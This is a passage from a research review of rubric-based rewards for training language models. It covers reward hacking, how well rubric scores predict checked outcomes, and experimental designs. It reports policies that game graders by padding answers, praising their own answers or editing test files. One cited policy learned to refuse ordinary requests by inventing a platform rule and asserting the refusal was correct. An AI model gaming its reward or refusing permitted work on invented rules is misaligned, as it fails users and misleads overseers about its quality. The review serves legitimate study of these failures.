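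Gupta and colleagues say that their theorems offer insight into how scoring can fail but do not refute fixed criteria in real settings. Their claim that new criteria for each prompt avoid the problem is an informal conjecture, and it assumes that the model can find criteria that track the true reward. In their survey, Chen and colleagues go further than the theorem supports when they write that the probability of a fixed rubric staying aligned with the true reward "approaches zero" as tasks become more diverse. The theorem shows that a bad case exists but does not establish how likely it is.

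### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, ask which errors in a reward do the most damage during training. They study an idealized policy that balances a high reward against staying close to the untrained model. This policy multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/β), up to a constant, where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. They assume that the true quality of the untrained model's responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the rewards have the same spread. If t(u) is the true quality of a response with reward u, the trained policy's average quality is

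∫₀¹ t(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

The exponential gives high-reward responses most of the influence. With β = 0.1, a perfect reward raises average quality from 0.50 to 0.90. Reversing the order of the worst half of responses leaves average quality at about 0.90, while reversing the order of the best half lowers it to about 0.60.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward must be accurate among the best responses. But the formula emphasizes the responses that score highest, whether or not they are good, so a bad response with a top score would also do great damage. The model also requires equally good responses to get equal rewards, and it doesn't allow a good response to tie with a better one. Rubrics with a few yes/no items produce many such ties.

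To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt, then add or rewrite criteria to capture the difference between two strong responses. "Good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "diverse" ones from a wider set of strong models. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 medical prompts with each kind of rubric and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model. They also measured how often each kind of rubric identified the better of two responses.

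| Rubric | Policy's win rate | Accuracy on pairs from the stronger model | Accuracy on pairs from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 21.7% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with one great pair | 26.5% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined with four great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

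The refined rubrics also delayed reward hacking. The policy's win rate began to fall after about 60 steps with the original rubrics, and after about 160 with rubrics refined on great and diverse responses.

The results fit the theory reasonably well, since accuracy rose more on the stronger model's responses than on the base model's. But the last refinement produced the best policy even though accuracy on the stronger responses fell from 49.2% to 47.9%, so something else must have helped. The comparisons also added information from stronger models to the rubrics. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which may have favored policies trained to match its preferences.

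Even the refined rubrics picked the better of two strong responses less than half the time, because the researchers counted ties as errors. They used a plain weighted average throughout to isolate the effect of the criteria and left better ways of combining the marks to future work.

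## Whether rubric scores predict outcomes that can be checked

Most of the evidence so far on graders' accuracy compares their scores with another judgment, such as an expert's grade or a stronger model's. A more direct test of whether a rubric measures real success uses tasks where each attempt gets both a rubric score and a checked result. If the rubric does measure success, the attempts it scores highly should pass the check more often than the others.

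### Two benchmarks from biology

In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents raw data on which genes are active at each place in a tissue. Each of the 24 tasks asked for a scientific conclusion without prescribing a method. One task concerned lung tumors whose cells carried inherited DNA edits, which show how closely cells are related. The agent had to find the parts of the original tumor most closely related to its distant metastases, then name the gene programs (sets of genes that act together) that were unusually active or inactive there. Answers had to use a fixed list of terms so that software could compare them with the accepted conclusion, and an attempt passed only if the whole graded answer matched.

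Each task also had a rubric covering decisions the researchers expected any sound analysis to get right. In the lung task, one such decision was to match metastases to tumor regions by their DNA edits, not by how similar their gene activity looked. Four AI judges, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, read the record of each attempt and marked it against the rubric.

Fifteen combinations of a model and agent software made 1,080 attempts, few of which passed. The best three combinations each passed 8 of 72. The judges scored 792 of the attempts, including 47 that passed. The passing attempts averaged 72.2% on the rubric and the failing ones 45.8%.

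*scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same design for 21 tasks with data on individual cells. Of 1,068 attempts, 125 passed. The average rubric score was 75.9% for attempts that passed and 58.7% for those that failed.

One way to summarize these gaps is to pick one passing and one failing attempt at random and ask how often the passing one has the higher score. This probability, called the AUC, was 0.79 in the spatial benchmark and 0.77 in the single-cell one, where guessing would give 0.5. The rank correlations between rubric score and result look much weaker, at 0.24 and 0.30, but they describe the same association. If a share p of attempts pass and few scores are tied, then

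rank correlation ≈ (2 × AUC − 1) × √(3p(1 − p))

When 5.9% of attempts pass, even a rubric that scored every pass above every failure would reach a correlation of only about 0.41.

Rubric scores and pass rates could be correlated because hard tasks lower both. To allow for this, the researchers subtracted each spatial task's average from both measures. The correlation among attempts at the same task was 0.340, down from 0.361 before the adjustment, so difficulty explains little of it. For this calculation they used a "replicate pass rate" instead of the result of a single attempt. Despite its name, this measure probably includes credit for partly right answers, because it was above zero for 275 attempts, and 47 passes in groups of three could account for at most 141.

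### Likely successes and actual successes

In the spatial benchmark, 34.2% of the attempts in the top tenth by rubric score passed, nearly six times the overall rate. A scientist with time to read only a few attempts would do well to start there. But accepting all of them unchecked would let through about 50 wrong conclusions and miss about 20 of the 47 right ones. Pass rates in the middle of the score range rose and fell irregularly, so a difference of a few points there meant little. In the single-cell benchmark, 47 of the 106 attempts in the top tenth passed.

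A rubric gives credit for each good step, even though one bad step can make the conclusion wrong. Suppose an attempt involves ten decisions, each with an independent 90% chance of being right. The average rubric score is 90%, but all ten decisions are right only 35% of the time.

When the researchers read 75 of the spatial attempts, they found agents that had done most of the analysis and then chosen the wrong final answer. Only 2 of 50 attempts passed a single-cell task in which agents had to decide whether one family of signals dominated the signaling between human and monkey cells in the same embryos. Agents often picked the family with the highest raw count, although no family clearly dominated after allowing for the direction of the signals and the contents of the reference database.

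The check can also err by rejecting a valid conclusion that the researchers didn't anticipate, so some attempts that scored high but failed the check may be sound science. Diks and colleagues say experts would need to audit the attempts to find out.

Rubric scores also depended on which model did the work. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, running in the same agent software, each passed 8 of 72 spatial attempts. Gemini averaged 46.5% on the rubric, while GPT-5.5 averaged about 63%. GPT-5.4 also averaged about 63% but passed only 4 attempts. After the researchers adjusted for the task and the checked result, the models' average scores still ranged from 26.8 points below what those factors predicted to 11.6 points above.

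The four judges' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.93, and the judges ranked the models in much the same order, but they could still share a bias. All four came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and those companies' models received the highest rubric scores. The judges may favor work that resembles their own, as some of the graders tested by Pombal and colleagues did. Alternatively, those models may do better analysis before they fail at the last step, which is what the researchers saw when they read the attempts. Judges from a third company would help distinguish between these explanations.

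### Sales conversations and payments

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, tested whether a rubric's scores predicted which customers paid. They studied a large Chinese matchmaking platform where consultants sell subscriptions over chat to parents seeking partners for their adult children. They sampled 60 conversations held by human consultants, 25 of which had led to a completed payment according to the company's records. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions.

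| Dimension | Weight in the rubric | Rank correlation with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 20% | 0.368 |
| Pacing (when to press and when to wait) | 20% | 0.354 |
| Empathy | 20% | 0.178 |
| Accuracy about the product | 10% | 0.156 |
| Handling objections | 15% | 0.143 |
| Consistency with the brand | 5% | 0.138 |
| Contextual memory | 10% | 0.018 |
| Weighted total | | 0.272 |

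Only the first two associations remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing seven dimensions. Contextual memory, which covers how well the consultant used earlier parts of the conversation, had almost no association with payment.

The total predicted payment less well than either of its two best parts because the other dimensions diluted them. The paper calls this total equally weighted, but its weights run from 5% to 20%, and equal weights gave a correlation of only 0.230. Raising pacing to 40% and dropping memory gave 0.351. With so few conversations, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.20 either way, so these differences are uncertain.

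A correlation of 0.272 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.66 under the formula above, given that 42% of the sampled customers paid. So the sales rubric separated successes from failures less well than the biology rubrics did, despite a similar correlation. Across the platform, only about 0.5% of conversations led to a payment, so most high-scoring conversations would still end without one.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even the strongest associations may not come from the consultant's skill. A parent who is ready to buy is easy to talk to, which can make the consultant's pacing look good.

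In a smaller pilot by the same researchers, ten conversations by the company's AI consultant averaged 2.62 on the rubric and five by human consultants averaged 2.47, yet none of the AI's conversations led to a sale. The AI had its largest lead on memory and trailed on pacing. The comparison wasn't fair, because the researchers had picked the human conversations from completed sales. Still, if a developer trained the AI on the total score, it could earn more reward by improving its memory further, with no reason to expect more sales.

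Payment is a checked outcome, but it may be a poor goal. Half of the successful human conversations examined showed a later loss of trust, and 43% mentioned a refund. Rewarding payments could train an agent to push parents into purchases they regret.

### Why the consulting scores matched more closely

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) reports a much stronger association. The researchers gave three AI agents 70 management-consulting tasks, each with about 15 yes/no checks. In one task, a clothing company must choose between a fixed shipping contract for $9.9 million and the spot market, where it also pays for fuel. A policy file contains a placeholder fuel price of $400 a ton but requires the current market price. The spot market looks cheaper at $400, costing $8.19 million, but it costs $9.97 million at the market price of $620,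 so the company should sign the contract.

Former consultants also scored each report from 0 to 3 on five criteria, including accurate data, sound analysis and correct execution. Across the 210 reports, the rank correlation between the average rubric score and the share of checks passed was 0.80. Within each agent's reports, it was between 0.75 and 0.77.

Part of the difference from the biology results comes from how the outcomes were scored. The consulting reports got partial credit for the share of 15 checks they passed, whereas the biology agents mostly got no credit. If both consulting measures followed bell curves and only the best 5.9% of reports counted as passes, a correlation of 0.80 would fall to about 0.40. Scoring can't explain the whole difference, though, because the spatial benchmark's more graded measure still correlated at only 0.361 with the rubric.

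The two consulting scores also weren't independent. The paper calls the checks deterministic, but an expert marked them, and the same expert gave the report its rubric scores. A second expert reviewed the marks and could change any score that the evidence didn't support. This reviewer was told to be suspicious when a report passed most of its numerical checks but scored low on execution, or the reverse. The review probably caught some careless marking, but it also made the two scores more likely to agree.

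The criteria also overlap with the checks, since a report with the wrong totals should lose points on both. Easy tasks may have raised both scores too, because Asthana and colleagues didn't subtract each task's average. The 0.80 is therefore weak evidence that a rubric marked independently would predict the checks equally well.

### When the score becomes the target

None of these four studies trained a model on its rubric, and the association can weaken once training pushes the score up.

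Suppose a biology rubric has an item for checking that the labels in a dataset are right. Of 100 attempts before training, 30 report having checked, and 12 of those (40%) pass. Only 7 of the other 70 (10%) pass, so the item looks useful. Training then teaches the agent to report a check every time, so all 100 attempts earn the mark. If the agent really does check, the pass rate may rise toward 40%. If it only adds the sentence, the rate stays at 19% and the item no longer predicts anything. The association before training can't show which will happen, because it is the same in both cases.

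Selecting responses by rubric score is a mild form of optimization, and rubric scores have still predicted checkable outcomes reasonably well under it. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had two models write 16 patches for each of 500 software problems. An AI agent explored the code and wrote a rubric, and a grader used the rubric to pick one patch without running any tests.

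| Share of problems solved, according to hidden tests | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Patch picked at random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Patch picked by rubric score | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Patch picked by the hidden tests | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Selecting answers with the rubric achieved 63% of the possible gain for the first model and 56% for the second. But picking the best of 16 moves the distribution of answers by about 1.8 nats, far short of the 10 or so at which OpenAI's policies typically began to get worse. The models were also not trained with the rubric. Raghavendra and colleagues leave that to future work and list reward hacking as one of the difficulties.

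Rubrics may also separate good outputs from bad ones less well as models improve. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* compared rubric scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, with test results for 7,291 patches from fifteen systems. The average AUC within a task was 0.826. But the gap in rubric scores between a system's passing and failing patches shrank from 0.480 for the weakest system to 0.062 for the strongest.

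Some of that narrowing reflects real improvement in the failing patches. Among the strongest system's failing patches, 29.8% passed at least some of the tests for the requested change, compared with 3.8% for the weakest. The systems hadn't trained on the rubrics, so the narrowing isn't evidence of reward hacking. But it suggests that a policy could improve until its remaining failures score almost as well as its successes, and the rubric would then provide little signal for further training.

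Some researchers have trained models on rubrics and then measured checked results. Bhattarai and colleagues and Gunjal and colleagues both used multiple-choice science questions. *Autorubric* reports a small experiment that trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on expert criteria for following instructions. On IFEval's automatic checks, the model's pass rate held steady or rose for eight of nine types of instruction. Its answers to held-out prompts also became a third shorter, unlike those of the medical policies that learned to pad. These results show that rubric training can carry over to checked tests, but they don't show whether it improves outcomes outside those tests.

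The closest case to a real outcome is *R^3* (2026), which describes a system that rewrites advertisements to comply with a platform's rules. Its training combined separate rewards for compliance, few changes, and coherent text. With the compliance reward alone, the system changed the text too much. In a three-day test on a live platform, advertisers adopted the full system's rewrites 21% more often, in relative terms, than those of a model trained on examples. The paper doesn't call its rewards a rubric. The live test also didn't include a system trained on a single overall score, so it can't show that separate criteria caused the gain.

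Other work doesn't measure an outcome that can be checked. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses rubrics that change during training and reports its gains on benchmarks of long answers, including HealthBench, which is also scored with rubrics. Chen and colleagues raised their AI consultant's pacing score from 1.60 to 2.70 by revising its instructions, but didn't test whether sales rose.

The biology benchmarks would suit the missing experiment. Researchers could train an agent on the rubrics for some tasks, leaving the final-answer check out of the reward. Before and after training, they could measure the correlation between rubric scores and final-answer results on new tasks.

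## How the placement of rubrics changes a comparison

An experimenter comparing outcome rewards with judgment rewards has to decide how to classify the rubric runs. That choice can shrink or even reverse the measured difference without any change in the policies' behavior.

### Adding rubric runs to either arm

Suppose each run trains one policy, and a run counts as hacked if its reward kept rising while a separate measure of quality stalled or fell. Let O, R and J be the shares of outcome, rubric and judgment runs that are hacked. The experimenter wants to know J − O.

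If rubric runs make up a share s of the outcome arm, that arm's rate is (1 − s)O + sR, which equals O + s(R − O). The measured gap is then

(J − O) − s(R − O)

If they make up a share t of the judgment arm instead, that arm's rate is J − t(J − R), and the measured gap is

(J − O) − t(J − R)

The distortion is small when rubric runs are similar to the runs they are grouped with. Suppose the rates are 10% for outcome runs, 45% for rubric runs and 50% for judgment runs.

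| Where the rubric runs go | Outcome arm | Judgment arm | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Half of the outcome arm | 27.5% | 50% | 22.5 points |
| Half of the judgment arm | 10% | 47.5% | 37.5 points |

Suppose, still with invented numbers, that rubric runs are the easiest to hack, with R at 70%, and that they make up 70% of the outcome arm. That arm's rate becomes 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 70% = 52%, so outcome rewards look slightly worse than judgment rewards, at 50%, even though the pure outcome runs had a fifth of the judgment runs' hacking rate. This reversal happens only if R is above J and s is above (J − O)/(R − O), which is two-thirds here. If the same rubric runs made up 70% of the judgment arm instead, that arm's rate would be 64%, and the gap would widen to 54 points.

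Nobody has measured these three rates under matched conditions, but some experiments suggest that R can be close to J. Liu and colleagues trained policies against a 14-billion-parameter grader that gave each response a single score, then repeated the training with a grader that also had a rubric for each prompt. The rubrics raised the fine-tuned grader's agreement with a stronger reference grader from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but the policies still hacked the reward in much the same way. R could also be above J, since marking medical criteria one by one led to less appropriate answers than scoring the whole list at once.

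O is not always low, either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes small experiments in which the policy had already learned to exploit a flawed automatic check. In one of them, GRPO raised the share of answers the check accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. This happened with all five random seeds, after only 320 sampled responses each.

The shares s and t also depend on which runs are available. Two reviewers could agree on every hacking rate and on where rubrics belong, but still report different gaps because one found more rubric experiments.

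### What else differs between the arms

Leaving out the rubric runs would fix the arithmetic, but the remaining runs would still differ in more than reward type. Outcome checks, for example, are most common in mathematics and code, while AI judges mostly grade open-ended writing and advice. Suppose reward type made no difference, and 10% of mathematics runs and 50% of medical runs ended in hacking. If 90% of the outcome runs were in mathematics and 90% of the judgment runs were in medicine, with the rest of each in the other subject, the hacking rates would be 14% for outcome runs and 46% for judgment runs, a 32-point gap due entirely to subject.

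Sorting by task instead doesn't solve this. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives separate practical advice for verifiable and non-verifiable tasks, but an experimenter can train a model on a verifiable task with a judgment reward, such as an AI judge's ratings of answers to arithmetic problems.

Grader strength can matter more than the format of the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues held the rubrics fixed and found that exploitation rose under a weak grader but stayed roughly level under a strong one. R could therefore be far higher in studies with weak graders than in studies with strong ones. *Judging the Judges* notes that earlier work on rubric rewards treated the choice of grader as a fixed implementation detail.

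Rewards with the same name can differ in whether the grader sees a reference answer. The grader in Gunjal and colleagues' simple Likert baseline had no reference, but the Likert grader in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* had to use one as a benchmark. Pooling the two as "overall ratings" would mix ratings made without a reference answer with comparisons against one.

Papers also differ in how they combine marks. *AdvancedIF* (2025), which trains models to follow complicated instructions, gives a reward of 1 if a response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. Both antibiotics answers would get 0 under that rule, because one leaves out the warning symptoms and the other gives a dose. The pair would then give GRPO no training signal, whereas the weighted sum gives the thorough answer a higher reward.

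A weighted sum can give different patterns of marks the same total, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. The cautious antibiotics answer scores 7 out of 10 without naming the symptoms. An answer that named them would also score 7 if it gave the dose and suggested no way to ease the cold. They instead use a statistical model from educational testing to estimate a response's quality from its pattern of marks, giving more influence to criteria that distinguish good responses from bad ones. On hard criteria, this gained 2.8 to 5.6 points over ordinary GRPO. Two "rubric" runs with identical lists and marks can therefore train on different rewards if they combine the marks differently.

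The word "hacked" covers several kinds of failure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, distinguishes exploiting a learned reward, passing only the visible tests, tampering with the testing environment, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. It argues that these "should not be pooled into one rate". A pooled rate would count a policy that edits a test file the same as one that pads its medical advice, though they need different remedies.

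### How surveys and papers place rubrics

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, by Wang and colleagues at Fudan University, discusses rubrics in two places. Its table of hacking mechanisms lists "rubric grading", along with learned reward models and AI judges, as a setting where policies exploit the evaluator. Its chapter on remedies covers rubrics under "Verifiable, rubricized reward interfaces", calls them a "critical middle ground", and concludes that writing out the criteria narrows the loopholes a policy can exploit.

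A reader who followed the survey's table would treat the hacking under Mahmoud and colleagues' weak grader as evidence against judgment rewards, while one who followed the chapter would treat it as evidence against the proposed remedy. The survey could be right in both places, because rubrics may be easy to hack but still harder to hack than a single overall score. Testing that claim requires separate estimates of R and J, and putting rubrics under either heading alone would hide the comparison.

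*CARE* (2026) treats a rubric as a kind of reward model. The usual remedy for a flawed reward model in training on human preferences is to collect fresh feedback and retrain it, so the paper proposes rewriting the rubric's criteria during training as new kinds of hacking appear. The analogy also leads the paper to trace hacking to loopholes or gaps in the rubric. It gives less attention to cases where the grader misapplies a sound criterion, although such errors probably did more damage than omissions in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. Someone who classed rubrics with software tests might have checked the grader for errors first.

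*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) counts an unusually wide range of rewards as outcome rewards. It describes training with verifiable rewards as rewarding responses that a "programmatic verifier" accepts, but its examples of faulty verifiers include AI judges that accept meaningless symbols, as well as test suites and final-answer checks. It therefore counts the failures of AI judges as evidence that outcome rewards are vulnerable. Test suites and answer checks alone would still support that conclusion, but they might suggest a lower rate of failure. The paper also warns that the setups of earlier studies vary too much to show what determines whether hacking grows.

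*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, gives the opposite impression because it uses a stricter division. It separates rewards that a program computes from rewards that a trained model assigns, and argues that flattery can't affect the result of a program running tests. This is true, but the claim would no longer hold for the whole first group if it included rubrics marked by a model, because some policies in Wang and colleagues' CHERRL experiments learned to earn reward by praising their own answers.

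Some runs don't fit either group because they use both kinds of reward. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues describe work that got better results by using answer checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones than by using either alone. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier attempts that added a reward model, or an AI judge that checks whether the response does what the user intended, to stop policies from gaming programmatic checks. Putting those runs in the outcome arm would credit outcome rewards with protection that came from a judge.

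### When the rubric is also the test

Experimenters can also distort a comparison by training a policy on rubrics and then evaluating it with rubrics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judgment training improves the real quality of answers by 5 points. Rubric training improves it by only 2, but also teaches the policy to mention items that rubrics often list, which adds 6 points on any rubric benchmark. On such a benchmark, judgment training would gain 5 points and rubric training 8, so the weaker method would appear better.

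The degree of this circularity depends on whether the test uses the same rubrics as the training, new rubrics by the same writers, or an unrelated list with the same grader. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* took its training and test rubrics from the same collections. It also acknowledges that it can't rule out shared biases, because it used the same reference models to check the graders and score the policies. Circularity can matter enough to reverse a result, as Mahmoud and colleagues found when judges worked without the rubric.

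Using a different AI judge is only a partial solution. *Rubric Dropout* defines hacking as a gap between the training reward and a measure of quality that is independent of the training grader and rubrics. It uses a stronger grader for that measure but cautions that this grader's errors might also change as the policy changes.

Liu and colleagues observed something close to this in one of their policies, trained from Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B. It learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for an essay about good habits, by inventing a platform rule against the request and adding a note saying that the refusal was correct. The reference grader gave these responses high scores even though they failed the user, and continued to do so after the researchers changed its instructions to describe the trick. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, the policy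 scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%.

Training can also lower a policy's score on a checked test while raising it on a judged one. The policy that Liu and Wang trained with a rival grader lost 3.2 points on IFEval (checked) but gained 9.1 on Arena-Hard (judged), or 2.5 after an adjustment for style.

Circularity does not always favor rubrics, however. In *ARES*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions separately with each of four rewards. Depending on the reward, the grader gave an overall score, applied a general rubric, compared the response with a reference answer, or applied a rubric written for the question. The last column below shows their seven-test average with IFEval left out.

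| Reward | HealthBench | IFEval | Average of seven tests | Average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 44.4 | 34.2 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| General rubric | 46.0 | 45.7 | 51.8 | 52.8 |
| Comparison with reference | 50.1 | 10.5 | 46.3 | 52.2 |
| Question-specific rubric | 41.5 | 54.9 | 52.7 | 52.3 |

Question-specific rubrics produced the best of the four policies on IFEval but the worst on HealthBench, which is itself scored with rubrics. Li and colleagues conclude that structured rubrics outperform overall judgments on average, but that result depends almost entirely on IFEval. Without it, the four averages are within 0.8 points of one another. An experimenter who had chosen only one of these two tests in advance could have found question-specific rubrics either best or worst, depending on the test.

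### A comparison with four conditions

A better experiment would use tasks with checkable answers and train the same policy under four rewards: an answer check, a rubric scored by programs, the same rubric scored by a model, and an overall score from that model.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, compared two rewards for training small Qwen3 models on school maths problems. The first reward was each model's own judgments of its answers. A hidden check compared the final answers with known solutions but played no part in that training. Over three runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. In a control with the same data and algorithm, which rewarded exact matches instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true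 accuracy barely changed.

Zhou's experiment also shows why every condition with a model grader needs the same instructions and information. The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer while looking at the policy's response, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. If the rubric grader worked out the answer first and the overall grader didn't, the comparison would attribute the effect of that step to the rubric.

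The tasks must also be hard enough to leave room for hacking. If A is the policy's accuracy, F the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and N the share of right answers it rejects, then

judge's pass rate − A = (1 − A)F − AN

This gap can't exceed 1 − A. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the policy answer without written reasoning. When the policy could reason and started at 84% accuracy, the gap after training was only about 9 points.

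The train puzzles that Helff and colleagues used would suit the full design, because a list of the eastbound trains can pass the ordinary answer check but not the renaming check. The four conditions might look like this:

| Condition | Who marks | How the reward is set |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | program | 1 if the rule sorts every train correctly, otherwise 0 |
| Program-marked rubric | program | separate credit for the eastbound trains, the westbound trains and the format |
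| Model-marked rubric | model | the same criteria and weights |
| Overall score | model | one rating, with the same puzzle, solution and criteria in view |

The experimenters would test every condition with the renaming check on new puzzles, and no condition would train on that check. This matters most for the answer-check condition. If the experimenters tested the policies with the ordinary check, that condition would show no hacking by definition, because its reward and its test would be the same.

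Coding experiments need a stricter test for the same reason. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an audit of 4,487 attempts that had passed five benchmarks. The audit generated extra tests, each of which the reference solution passed, and found faults in 34.4% of the attempts.

The overall score might be the safest reward on these puzzles, since a model could mark down a list of trains for not being a rule, even though the program accepts it. The design doesn't depend on programs being harder to fool.

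Training both policies for the same number of steps doesn't ensure equal optimization, because partial credit lets the rubric policy learn from puzzles it never fully solves, so it may change faster. Experimenters should also compare the policies when they have moved equally far from the starting model. They should report accuracy alongside hacking, because a policy that learns nothing has little chance to hack. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), two training methods without verifiable rewards produced little hacking on a number-puzzle task, but also little improvement in accuracy.

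With five seeds per condition, the estimate of a yes/no hacking rate would be rough, with a standard error of about 22 points if the true rate is 50%. Distinguishing 45% from 50% with a standard error of 2.5 points on the difference would take about 800 runs per condition. A continuous measure is more practical, such as the share of each policy's highly rewarded answers that fail the renaming check, with the threshold for "highly rewarded" fixed before training.

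### Three arms, a scale or a crossed design

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the four conditions gave failure shares of 10%, 15%, 45% and 50%, in the order of the table. Of the 40-point difference between the answer check and the overall score, 5 points would come from itemizing the program's checks, 30 from replacing the program with a model, and 5 from replacing the model's separate marks with one rating.

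A comparison with three arms, for outcome, rubric and judgment rewards, would preserve the 40-point gap. But if programs graded half the rubric runs and models graded the other half, the rubric arm would average 30%, which describes neither half. With five seeds per arm, the experiment would need 15 runs, the fewest of the three options. Three arms make most sense for reviewing published studies, where nobody can change the grader. Without any new runs, a reviewer can also calculate the gap with rubrics left out, then with rubrics in the outcome arm, and then with rubrics in the judgment arm. If the gap's sign differs between these calculations, the review can't support a conclusion about the two original groups.

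A graded scale would place each reward between pure judgment and a pure outcome check. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar scale for questions about images. Its first reward checks only the form of the answer, the second also checks for keywords from a reference answer, and the third also checks for visual evidence. However, a keyword program checked that evidence for safety questions and an AI model checked it for charts, so the effect of the grader can't be separated from the effect of the task.

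A scale can include many intermediate rewards, but someone has to choose their positions. If the overall score is at 0, the model-marked rubric at 0.25, the program-marked rubric at 0.75 and the answer check at 1, a straight line fitted to the four invented rates falls by 44 points between 0 and 1. Moving the two rubrics to 0.75 and 0.9 reduces the fall to 36 points, although every policy behaved the same. The checked share of the weight can't determine the positions, because its influence changes during training. Testing a scale of five levels with five seeds each would take 25 runs.

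The four-condition experiment crosses itemizing with the type of grader, so it can show whether itemizing has a different effect with each grader. It needs 20 runs. In the invented results, itemizing raises the failure share by 5 points when a program grades and lowers it by 5 when a model grades. A three-arm comparison would not show this, and averaging over both graders would make itemizing appear to have no effect. The answer check and the program-graded rubric differ in partial credit as well as itemizing, so a careful version would add a condition that grades the criteria separately but gives reward only when all are met, bringing the total to 25 runs.

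The cost of grading depends mostly on which model does it. At the prices in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, marking the rubrics for 96,000 responses would cost about $43 with Gemma 4 26B and about $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6. In that study, marking criteria one at a time took 11.6 calls per response, and marking up to three together took 4.3. An overall score needs one call. Writing rubrics during training adds more calls. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which trained a model to show clothes on photographs of people, each step took 24 calls with rubrics and 12 with direct scores.

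Training itself can take far more compute. Liu and colleagues used 64 GPUs for about 120 hours, or roughly 7,700 GPU-hours, to train one policy against a reasoning grader for 1,200 steps. The reference grader's scores rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps, so a shorter experiment could have missed the rise.

The crossed design also restricts the choice of tasks, because programs and models must both be able to mark the same criteria. No program can reliably decide whether an answer about antibiotics explains the danger clearly, so the experiment would have to leave out many of the criteria that lead developers to use rubrics.
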